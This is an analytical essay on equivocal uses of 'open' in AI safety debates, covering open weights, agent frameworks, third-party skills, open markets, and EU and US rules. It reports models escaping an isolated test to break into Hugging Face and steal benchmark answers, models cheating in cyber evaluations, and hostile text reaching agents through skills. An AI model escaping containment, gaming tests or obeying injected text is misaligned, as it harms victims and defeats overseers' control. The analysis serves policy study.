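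Extensions let outsiders act inside a system that is otherwise closed, and the evidence is strongest here. Auditors have confirmed by hand that some skills on ClawHub were malicious, and Li, Guo and colleagues exploited flaws in others. It is still uncertain how often such skills harm firms that check what they install.

An extension can also connect a closed agent to an open system. An OpenClaw agent ignores strangers by default, but once its owner had installed the Moltbook skill, it visited a public site several times a day and read strangers' posts. The owner had approved the skill but not the accounts behind the posts. If an employee gave the manufacturer's purchasing agent a similar skill, perhaps for a forum where buyers compare steel prices, the list of approved suppliers would stay the same, but anyone on the forum could put text in front of the agent that holds the price ceiling.

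## Safety arguments that shift between meanings of "open"

Because the six kinds of openness can occur separately, evidence about one is weak evidence about another. People sometimes give such evidence too much weight in safety arguments. For example, any supplier may enter an open tender, and anyone may read open software, but it doesn't follow that anyone may read the quotes in an open tender. Drawing that conclusion would be an equivocation, an error in which a word changes meaning between the steps of an argument.

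A shift in the meaning of "open" is harder to notice when the steps of an argument are pages apart or one is left unstated. Writing out every step and replacing "open" with a fuller phrase, such as "with public weights", makes the shift easier to see. If the conclusion no longer follows, it may still be true. Often the argument works if "open" keeps one meaning throughout and a premise is added, but that premise must also be true.

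### From the Hugging Face attack to limits on open weights

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into some of its servers and taken credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

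Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

An argument from this incident to limits on open models might go as follows:

1. AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a company over the open internet. ("Open" describes the network.)
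2. Open AI systems are therefore dangerous. ("Open" could mean connected to the internet or available to the public.)
3. Governments should therefore limit open models. ("Open" means that the weights are public.)

The second step hides the change of meaning. The weights of both attacking models were secret, so the attack is not an example of what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that the incident "did not involve open weights at all". That is true of the attack, but the response did involve open weights.

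Few people, if any, seem to have made the argument in this form. The blogger Scott Alexander asks in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* who leads the campaign against open weights and answers, "Nobody's admitted to it." A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* says that nobody in Washington is pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that the worry is about Chinese models, most of which "just happen to be open-weight".

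The American government did consider limits that summer, but the attack does not seem to have been the main reason. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the same day that Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* credits K3 with sending the debate "into overdrive". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered in 2025 whether to put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American customers without a licence. The article, published on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, attributes the renewed interest to Kimi and to changes of staff, though it also mentions "fresh cybersecurity fears".

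Officials' public complaint was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was defending open-weight models at the same time. The administration had made a similar complaint about copying in April, well before the attack (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026).

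Some accounts give the attack a larger role. Columbia IGP describes the technology companies' open letter of 24 July as a plea against restrictions "in response" to the breach, but the letter doesn't mention the breach. Forlini (2026) writes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that one aim of a ban was to prevent a crippling cyber incident. The attack may therefore have added urgency, but concern about Chinese competition and distillation explains more of the timing.

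The administration then dropped the idea for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) found that the White House's August framework left open models alone. By mid-October, Washington had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

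*AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, drew a different conclusion from the incident and cited it when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. They were concerned about models that escape their guardrails or have weak ones, whether or not the weights are public.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) draws the opposite conclusion about openness. He points out that a closed model attacked, other closed models refused to help, and an open one assisted the defence. He argues that open models make cyber defence easier and that openness "casts sunlight on technology". The incident supports the first claim, because Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could block it and no stolen credentials had to be sent outside the company. But the second claim is about whether outsiders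 can see how a technology works, and nobody at Hugging Face needed to look inside GLM-5.2. Hugging Face was more cautious than Ng, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders, so a closed model can sometimes fill the same need, though only with its developer's approval.

Cybersecurity writer Tom Uren makes the best argument that the attack is a reason to worry about published weights. His *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) uses "open" in only one sense. Closed models with reduced safeguards carried out a serious attack. Open-weight models will probably be able to do the same before long, since AISI found them only four to seven months behind. Anyone can remove their safeguards, so publishing such weights would put attacks like this one within reach of many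 more people.

This argument is valid, and its premises are at least plausible. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that thousands of models with their guardrails deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face. The premise that open-weight models will soon catch up is weaker, because AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3's cyber skills significantly below those of other frontier models. The attack was also expensive, since OpenAI's models used substantial computing power just to reach the internet, more than a teenager with a downloaded copy could easily afford.

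Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is more direct evidence of misuse than the Hugging Face attack. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the report doesn't establish whether the hackers ran their own copy or used a hosted one.

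Even so, Uren's argument doesn't justify the limits that Washington was considering. He opposes an outright American ban because these models meet a need that American developers haven't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban for another reason, writing in a statement on Anthropic's website that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If American firms were banned from using the models, the hackers could still use their copies.

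### From open-source software to open weights

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. By 3 August it had more than 270, according to Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026). The new signatories included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and OpenClaw. Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories begin with the history of software. In the 1980s, open-source pioneers created an ecosystem in which developers could "study, modify, and improve" one another's programs, and software made in this way now supports most of the internet. The United States, they write, faces "a similar choice" with AI. Their safety argument has three steps:

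1. Open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. ("Open" means that the source code is public and reusable.)
2. Open-weight models let a broad community examine, test and strengthen them. ("Open" means that the weights are public.)
3. Openness may therefore be one of the most important paths to AI safety. ("Open" could mean either.)

The signatories don't hide the change from code to weights, and they hedge their claim with "may". The argument is an analogy, so it depends on whether the three verbs mean the same thing for weights as for code.

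The ability to study software carries over in part to open-weight models. Suppose the manufacturer suspects that its purchasing agent favours suppliers from one country. If an ordinary program ranked the quotes, a programmer could read the ranking rule. With an open-weight model, the firm would have to invent thousands of pairs of quotes that differ only in the supplier's country and compare the rankings. The signatories themselves speak of examining models' "behavior". Anyone with the weights can run such tests without the developer's consent, which is an advantage, but the tests reveal only the faults they trigger. ekr (2026) warns in a draft paper on AI security that even a model on one's own machine may behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it.

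Modifying carries over best, through fine-tuning, but the results can be more dangerous for other people. A programmer who deletes the password check from a copy of an accounting program endangers mainly their own accounts, while someone who removes a model's refusals may get a better tool for attacking others. This difference isn't absolute, since hacking tools can be open source too. The signatories concede that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse".

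The ability to improve shared work carries over least from open-source software to open models. When a volunteer fixes a fault in an open-source program, the maintainers can read the changed lines and include them in the next release for everyone who updates. There is no equally reliable way to combine the work of a thousand people who have each fine-tuned a copy of a model. The next version usually comes from the developer's own training. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that open-source software thrives on donated labour, whereas training a model also needs costly hardware and energy, and nobody has settled who will pay for it.

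Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten and writes that people can use open weights "but not improve upon" them. That is too strong, because a firm can make a model better at its own tasks and other developers can learn from the model's outputs, which is one reason the signatories defend distillation. But these improvements mostly benefit whoever makes them and aren't merged into a common version the way software fixes are.

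One way to repair the argument is to use the demanding sense throughout and apply the record of open-source software only to models whose developers publish the weights, code and data under open-source licences. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source AI models" in its full title. The analogy with software is closer for such models because researchers could trace a fault to the data, but it would apply to very few capable models.

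The other way to repair the argument is to limit it to open weights and make a weaker claim. More people can test a model if its weights are public, so its flaws should become known sooner. This version holds up, but finding a flaw doesn't fix it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 US government report, notes that common mitigations don't reliably work on models with widely available weights. It adds that experiments on such models can help researchers prepare defences but also reveal new ways to attack closed models.

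Amodei accepts the letter's economic claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The letter does not use that word for either claim, so he is answering a stronger argument than the signatories made. His counterexample is still relevant. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes install a fix the same day. The balance between attack and defence therefore differs from field to field, and the record of open-source software is mainly evidence about computer security.

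Journalists also blur the two senses. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) describes small companies that use "open-source software" to make their own versions of Claude or ChatGPT, then quotes the letter on open-weight models. A reader could easily conclude that securing a firm's software tools also secures its model.

### From public code to an auditable ecosystem

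Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, gave a common reply to security worries at a conference in Lisbon. He said that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models and that this also allows people to fix them, as Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports. The same idea applies more naturally to an agent framework, whose code people can actually read. A careless listener might extend it to everything that people build with the framework:

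1. The framework is open. (Its source code is public.)
2. Anyone can audit what is open. (This holds for public source code.)
3. The ecosystem of agents that use the framework is open. (Anyone's agent may join.)
4. Anyone can therefore audit the ecosystem.

Gilbert himself doesn't draw this conclusion. He says that each business must secure the whole system it deploys, "which the model is part of".

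Suppose a supplier's agent promises another firm bolts at a third of the usual price, and the bolts never arrive. Both firms use OpenClaw. An auditor wants to know whether the supplier's agent made a mistake or followed a dishonest instruction. OpenClaw's public code can't settle this, because it doesn't contain the supplier's instructions, the agent's memory or the record of what the agent did. The supplier may also have changed its copy of the code, and the MIT licence doesn't require it to disclose changes.

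Hugging Face's investigation shows what an auditor can learn from outside. The company had detailed records of the attack on its own servers and could see that the agents seemed to use a framework for security research. But it could not identify the model, or even tell whether it was a closed model with defeated safeguards or an open-weight one without any. The answer came from OpenAI, which had records from the attacking side.

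If "open" means open source throughout, the argument supports only the modest conclusion that anyone can audit the framework's code. Such audits are still useful because one reviewer may find a fault that affects thousands of firms, and the manufacturer can check whether the framework records every payment before asking suppliers to rely on those records. An audit applies to other firms' agents only if they run the same code, which outsiders normally can't confirm. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so a supplier could prove that it runs the version that auditors reviewed. Its agent's private instructions and the model's choices would still be hidden.

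Auditing the ecosystem itself requires records from all the firms involved and the right to see them. Public code can make such an audit cheaper, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Bank auditors routinely examine closed systems because banks have to give them access. If the manufacturer wants to investigate failed deliveries, a clause in its supply contracts about keeping and sharing logs would help more than a rule that every supplier use an open-source framework.

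### From a fixed group to strangers' agents

The phrase "open environment" makes another mistake easy. The manufacturer might reason like this:

1. The purchasing agent behaved safely in an open environment. (It had no complete model of the setting, which included unfamiliar ordering systems, but the testers had chosen every other agent.)
2. The public market is an open environment. (No common authority governs it, and any supplier's agent may join.)
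3. The purchasing agent will therefore behave safely in the public market.

People probably make this inference more often when reading a test score than when writing for publication. The published evidence encourages it, because 42 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang, Xu and colleagues examined had a fixed set of agents.

A calculation shows how little such a test reveals about strangers. Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 trial negotiations with the agents of three contracted suppliers, and none goes wrong. If the trials are independent and alike, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate with these agents is below about 0.3 per cent, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. In a public market, the rate of failures that hostile agents cause is

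*f* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is the share of negotiations with hostile agents and *s* is the share of those that succeed in cheating the manufacturer. If 5 per cent of the negotiations are hostile and 20 per cent of these succeed, *f* is 1 per cent, more than three times the upper limit from the trials. The trials contained no hostile agents, so they provide no estimate of *s* at all. Neither number stays fixed, either. A fraudster who finds a message that works can send it again under other names, so both may rise after the agent goes into service.

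Bad test results generalize to the real world more easily than good ones. One successful break-in during a test proves that a model can break in, at least under those conditions, while a test with no break-ins covers only the situations the testers tried. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that its models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which is reasonable, since the attack took place in the real world.

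Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. AISI says every model it has tested has tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, Forlini reports. OpenAI's models went to great lengths to find the answers to a single benchmark. An agent that looks for shortcuts when tested alone might do the same in a market, where other agents can offer them.

If membership is fixed in every step, the argument works. An agent that dealt safely with three suppliers' agents in a good test will probably keep doing so in service, as long as those suppliers don't change the models behind their agents. If membership is open in every step, the testers must include agents they didn't build, some of which try to cheat. The test would then estimate *s* for the tricks the testers' opponents thought of, but not for tricks strangers invent later.

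Results about what the purchasing agent is unable to do still carry over from a fixed group to strangers. If the agent has no access to the payment system, no message from a stranger can make it pay. The manufacturer can establish this by checking the agent's permissions, without predicting who will write to it.

### Do the senses share one value?

Supporters of openness can answer that "open" has one core meaning, access without permission, and that its different senses apply this meaning to different parts of a system. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave a short version of this argument when he explained the choice of GLM-5.2 to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

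The idea that openness removes the need for permission fits these cases well. A firm can run a model with public weights without the developer's permission, and it can change the code of an open-source framework without the vendor's. Extensions let outsiders add tools, open membership lets new suppliers bid, and open standards let both write compatible software, all without private arrangements. The idea also explains why the same people often support several kinds of openness. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) argues that promoting several attributes of openness together can serve accountability, competition, education and even security.

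Open-ended tasks fit differently, if they fit at all. When an employee asks the purchasing agent for a cheaper way to fasten panels, the agent gains the freedom to take steps that nobody approved one by one, but no outsider gains access to anything. Someone can support permissionless access for people without supporting it for machines.

"Without permission" also needs qualifying, because most kinds of openness remove one gatekeeper and leave others in place. Kimi K3's licence still requires some companies to sign an agreement, and ClawHub can remove a skill. A supplier may be free to send a quote but still need the manufacturer's approval to get paid.

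The shared value of acting without permission doesn't fix the four arguments. It is a reason to want several kinds of openness, but not evidence that they have the same effects. Public code's benefits for computer security don't carry over to public weights just because both let people act without permission. The same value can also count against openness in a particular case. Delangue points out that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities, but a tool that anyone can use without permission is available to both. Fraudsters can likewise send quotes in an open market without permission.

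Delangue's best reply is about who decides. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," he says in OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had a legitimate need that no provider had anticipated, and it had no time to argue its case during an attack. If a few companies decide in advance who counts as a defender, they will sometimes be wrong, and small organisations will find it hardest to get an exception. This is a good reason to keep capable open-weight models available. It is a weaker reason to open a tender or a tool registry to everyone, because the people who control access to these are often the ones an impostor would harm.

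### Who keeps control

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that talk of "open" AI often hides how concentrated the industry is. They accept that openness can make AI systems more transparent and easier to reuse and extend. But they find that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power, because a few companies still control much of the computing power, data, labour and development frameworks behind AI. They also criticise people who apply ideas from open-source software to AI without checking whether those ideas fit.

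The July letter's signatories give this criticism some support. Nvidia, which signed it, sells the chips on which open-weight models run, and Forlini notes that these models could become a larger part of its business as OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, also signed. Two writers at the firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), describe a contest over "who builds the best platform for building models" in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, and expect the winning models to become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. A company that supplies infrastructure can have a great deal of power even if it gives the infrastructure away.

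The other side's interests are just as plain. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, which Amodei denies. These interests don't show that an argument is wrong, but they are a good reason to check its steps.

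Developers also keep control of what they publish next. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, who directs products at Z.ai, as saying in 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". This commercial reason may not last. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. By then, the Chinese government had proposed export controls that could cover some model weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Firms with older Qwen weights could keep using them but could not get the new version on the same terms.

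Supporters of open weights can answer that dispersing some power is better than dispersing none. According to Cybernews, the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Firms that stay with a closed model can still use the option of switching to bargain with their provider. But lower costs don't disprove Widder, Whittaker and West's claim about power, because cheaper models can coexist with a concentrated market for chips and data centres.

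### "More risk by definition"

Cybernews reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". It does follow from the definition that the developer cannot monitor every copy or take any of them back, since anyone can download the weights. After the July attack, OpenAI says it deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. No developer could do that to a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's computers. Artzi adds that when a model breaks into someone's systems, it helps to have a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face did.

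Releasing a model's weights by definition means losing control of it, but doesn't necessarily increase risk. A small model that sorts invoices adds almost no risk, even if nobody can recall it. A closed model may be more dangerous than an open-weight one if it is more capable and its developer fails to contain it, as happened in July. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes that even the best scientists and engineers don't yet know how to prevent such incidents.

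Amodei's position is more careful than Princen's. He thinks open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk, because of the same problems with monitoring and recall, but he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He writes that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and he wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiered releases, with tiers that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

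Testing before release matters more for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can't recall a dangerous capability once the weights are published. The same reason applies to some extent to published source code, but not to most other kinds of openness. For example, a manufacturer that has opened its tender can close it again, although it can't take back a price ceiling that its agent has already revealed.

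## What laws and policies mean by "open"

Legal rules that use the word "open" can be compared by which sense of the word triggers them, what legal effects start or stop as a result, and whether the risk from an agent rises and falls with openness in that sense. The most detailed rules in force are European.

### The AI Act's four exceptions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It relaxes its requirements for free and open-source releases in four places. All four remain after the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, and they appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

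| Provision | What it covers | What falls away | Where the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems under a free and open-source licence | The whole Act | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and Article 50's transparency duties |
| Article 25(4) | Tools and components that a third party publishes under such a licence | The duty to sign an agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses them | General-purpose models |
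| Article 53(2) | General-purpose models under such a licence, with public weights and information on architecture and usage | Technical documentation for authorities and for firms that build on the model | Models with systemic risk |
| Article 54(6) | The same models, from developers outside the EU | The duty to appoint a representative in the EU | Models with systemic risk |

Whether a system or tool counts as open depends on its licence. For a model to count as open, its developer must also publish the weights. Openness does not depend, under any of the four, on whether an agent accepts skills from strangers, works on a vague request or deals with unknown suppliers.

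A developer that qualifies for the exception must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them against deliberate misuse, report serious incidents and protect them from attackers, even if the weights are public. Protection from attackers achieves little, however, when anyone can download the model.

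The exception in Article 2(12) tracks risk fairly well because it depends on use. If every part of the manufacturer's purchasing agent is open source, including the model, most of the Act doesn't apply while the agent buys bolts. If the personnel department uses the same agent to rank job applications, it becomes high-risk and loses the exception, although the duties for high-risk systems now start only on 2 December 2027. The exception also doesn't cover Article 50, so if the agent writes to a human salesperson, its provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. But the list of high-risk uses isn't based on permissions, so an agent that can pay invoices and install software isn't high-risk for that reason alone, whether its code is open or closed.

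The exception for models has less to do with agents, but it removes documentation that a firm building an agent would otherwise get from the model's developer. The firm can test the weights itself, though a small company may lack the staff.

### Which licences count

A model qualifies only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Developers may still ask for credit and require that copies carry similar terms. They may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

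GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a plain MIT licence, should pass this test. Kimi K3 should fail it, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot would then have to document K3 and appoint a European representative, as a closed developer outside the EU would, even though nearly everyone calls the model open-weight. Kimi K2's requirement to display its name is harder to judge, because developers may require credit but may not base restrictions on the number of users.

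GLM-5.3 is also a borderline case. Z.ai's security review for the largest hosting companies resembles a safety term, but it applies based on revenue rather than dangerous use, and Z.ai sets its scope. GLM-5.3 would probably lose the exception because of this clause, even though the clause doesn't make an agent that runs on GLM-5.3 any riskier.

A developer can also lose the exceptions by making money from the release. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret it) excludes components that developers sell or otherwise monetise, for example through technical support or a platform, or by using personal data for purposes other than security and compatibility. Publishing a component in an open repository doesn't count as monetising it, and the Commission's guidelines allow optional paid services alongside a model that stays freely available. Z.ai can therefore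 sell access to GLM-5.3-Flash on its own servers without losing the exceptions, but it would probably lose them if it gave the weights only to customers who bought support. Again, a firm can learn little about risk from this distinction, since a paying customer may well get faults fixed sooner.

### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can reach them, and fix vulnerabilities. The Act scheduled the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities for 11 September 2026 and most other duties for 11 December 2027. It covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

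The Act also created a role between volunteer and manufacturer, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use but is not their manufacturer. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

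The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, since companies build products on OpenClaw. Microsoft, which built Scout on it, would be a manufacturer and would have to check the OpenClaw code in its product. Someone who publishes a free skill as a hobby is probably neither.

The rule depends on whether the source code is public and who profits from it. Neither factor closely matches the risk, because the same fault in OpenClaw endangers both a person who downloaded it for free and a paying customer of Scout. The rule assigns the work to those with the money to do it. This is defensible, because volunteers who had to do a manufacturer's paperwork might stop publishing, and firms would then lose code that they can now inspect.

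### American proposals since July 2026

The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that in July the White House and Congress were weighing proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. By late 2026 neither had adopted such a limit, and most of the proposals still under consideration use criteria other than whether a model's weights are published.

The broadest measure is a bill introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its safety-framework and audit requirements apply to developers with revenues above 50 million dollars and at least 1 billion dollars of AI spending over three years. California's law on frontier models, excerpted by CounselStack, uses the same computing threshold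 but sets its revenue threshold at 500 million dollars a year.

Openness matters in two parts of the bill. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment, as does selling access. Releasing the weights of an existing model may also count as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This trigger fits the danger well, since nobody can recall published weights. It applies only to models, so it would not affect an agent framework or a skill registry.

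The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her party won both chambers in November. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the old Congress ends in early January, so she would probably have to reintroduce it.

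An earlier bill, from March, does use the term "open-source". According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), it would exempt "fully open-source" models from new disclosure rules, and the meaning of "fully" is likely to be disputed. If the phrase requires public training data, as the G7's highest level does, the exemption would reach very few capable models, but if a permissive licence is enough, it would reach many, including some whose developers have kept the training data private. The bill was still in committee at its last recorded step.

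On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations come from two Republican chairmen and are not law.

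The report's argument is about open weights, but the proposed ban would depend on the developer's country. It would cover even a Chinese model that customers can reach only through its maker's servers, and would exempt an American open-weight model, however easily a user could strip its safeguards. If the manufacturer supplied panels to a federal agency and ran its purchasing agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, it might have to replace the model.

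Derivative models would make such a rule hard to apply. The committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They examined Anysphere, whose coding product Cursor runs on a model built from a Moonshot base model. Whoever drafts the rule would have to decide whether a model with a Chinese base and extensive American training still counts as Chinese-developed.

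The chairmen's main argument for acting is about dependence. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They also cite recent breaches at South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running a DeepSeek model. Open-source software and open model weights both contributed to that attack, and a rule about weights would have covered only the model.

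Evidence on agents supports distinguishing between models, but not by whether their weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, in which agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on GPT-5 or Opus 4. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that a model with public weights need not be easy to hijack.

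The institute therefore wants more American releases. It proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill with a similar aim advanced in Congress in September. The bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

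Opponents of restrictions make two main points. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The Atlantic Council adds that the government already has narrower tools, such as prosecuting credential fraud, restricting access to chips, and declining to buy particular products. This second objection applies to only some of the chairmen's proposals. Their proposed ban on government use is itself a purchasing decision, but their proposals for critical infrastructure go beyond purchasing.

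The security think tank CNAS (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It wants the government to gather evidence on the risks while acting directly against China's AI developers, rather than impose a ban or do nothing.

The administration has been cautious. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing in November whether to make American companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticises the government's voluntary safety review of new models for apparently excluding open-weight ones.

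The US Commerce Department's most drastic action on AI models so far applied to closed models. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Regulators can restrict a hosted model through its developer at any time, but if the weights had been published, they would have had to act before the release.

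### Three cases under these rules

**An open-source framework running a closed model.** Suppose the manufacturer's agent is OpenClaw running on Claude Opus. Anthropic gets none of the AI Act's open-source exemptions because the model's weights are secret. The framework's developers can rely on the exception for published components in Article 25(4). It is less clear whether Article 2(12) covers the assembled agent, since only part of it has an open-source licence, and a cautious firm would assume that it doesn't. This matters little while the agent buys bolts, which isn't a high-risk use. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the framework's openness also affects whether its supporters are stewards or manufacturers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to Anthropic because of its computing power and spending, but not to the framework.

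None of these rules takes into account that an agent such as Claude Code accepts extensions from anyone, although third-party skills are the main way for strangers to get inside it. Under the AI Act it is a closed product, but general duties still apply. A firm that installs a skill to make its purchasing agent rank job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose, and under Article 25(1) may become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor, as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, must limit the ways attackers can reach its product. But that Act's duty to check third-party components covers those the manufacturer builds in, not skills that users add later.

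The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, but many skills on ClawHub are only plain text. A skill that tells an agent in ordinary words to copy passwords may therefore not be software under the Act. If the registry that distributes the skill serves users in the EU, the Digital Services Act still requires it to let people report illegal content, and the registry risks liability if it knows about such content and leaves it up.

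**A marketplace where any agent may trade.** None of the rules compared here contains a duty that starts or stops when outsiders' agents may join a system. This finding comes from a narrow search, which covered the AI Act's provisions on scope, definitions, open-source exceptions, deployers and general-purpose models; the main definitions and duties of the Cyber Resilience Act; the definitions in the FRONTIER Act and California's law; and the stated triggers of the other American proposals. The search did not cover national case law or most rules for particular industries.

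Two passages in the AI Act come close. Article 58 requires regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI, to be "open to any applying provider" that meets the criteria, but this rule covers the admission of companies to a test scheme. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with "other AI systems". The provider of a high-risk agent would therefore have to consider what strangers' agents might do to it, whether it meets them in an open market or a closed group.

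A closer parallel is the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments, MiFID II, which requires exchanges to admit members under transparent, non-discriminatory rules and to have them test their trading algorithms. The directive doesn't cover markets for goods like steel bolts, but it shows that legislators can regulate a market's admission policy and its members' software together.

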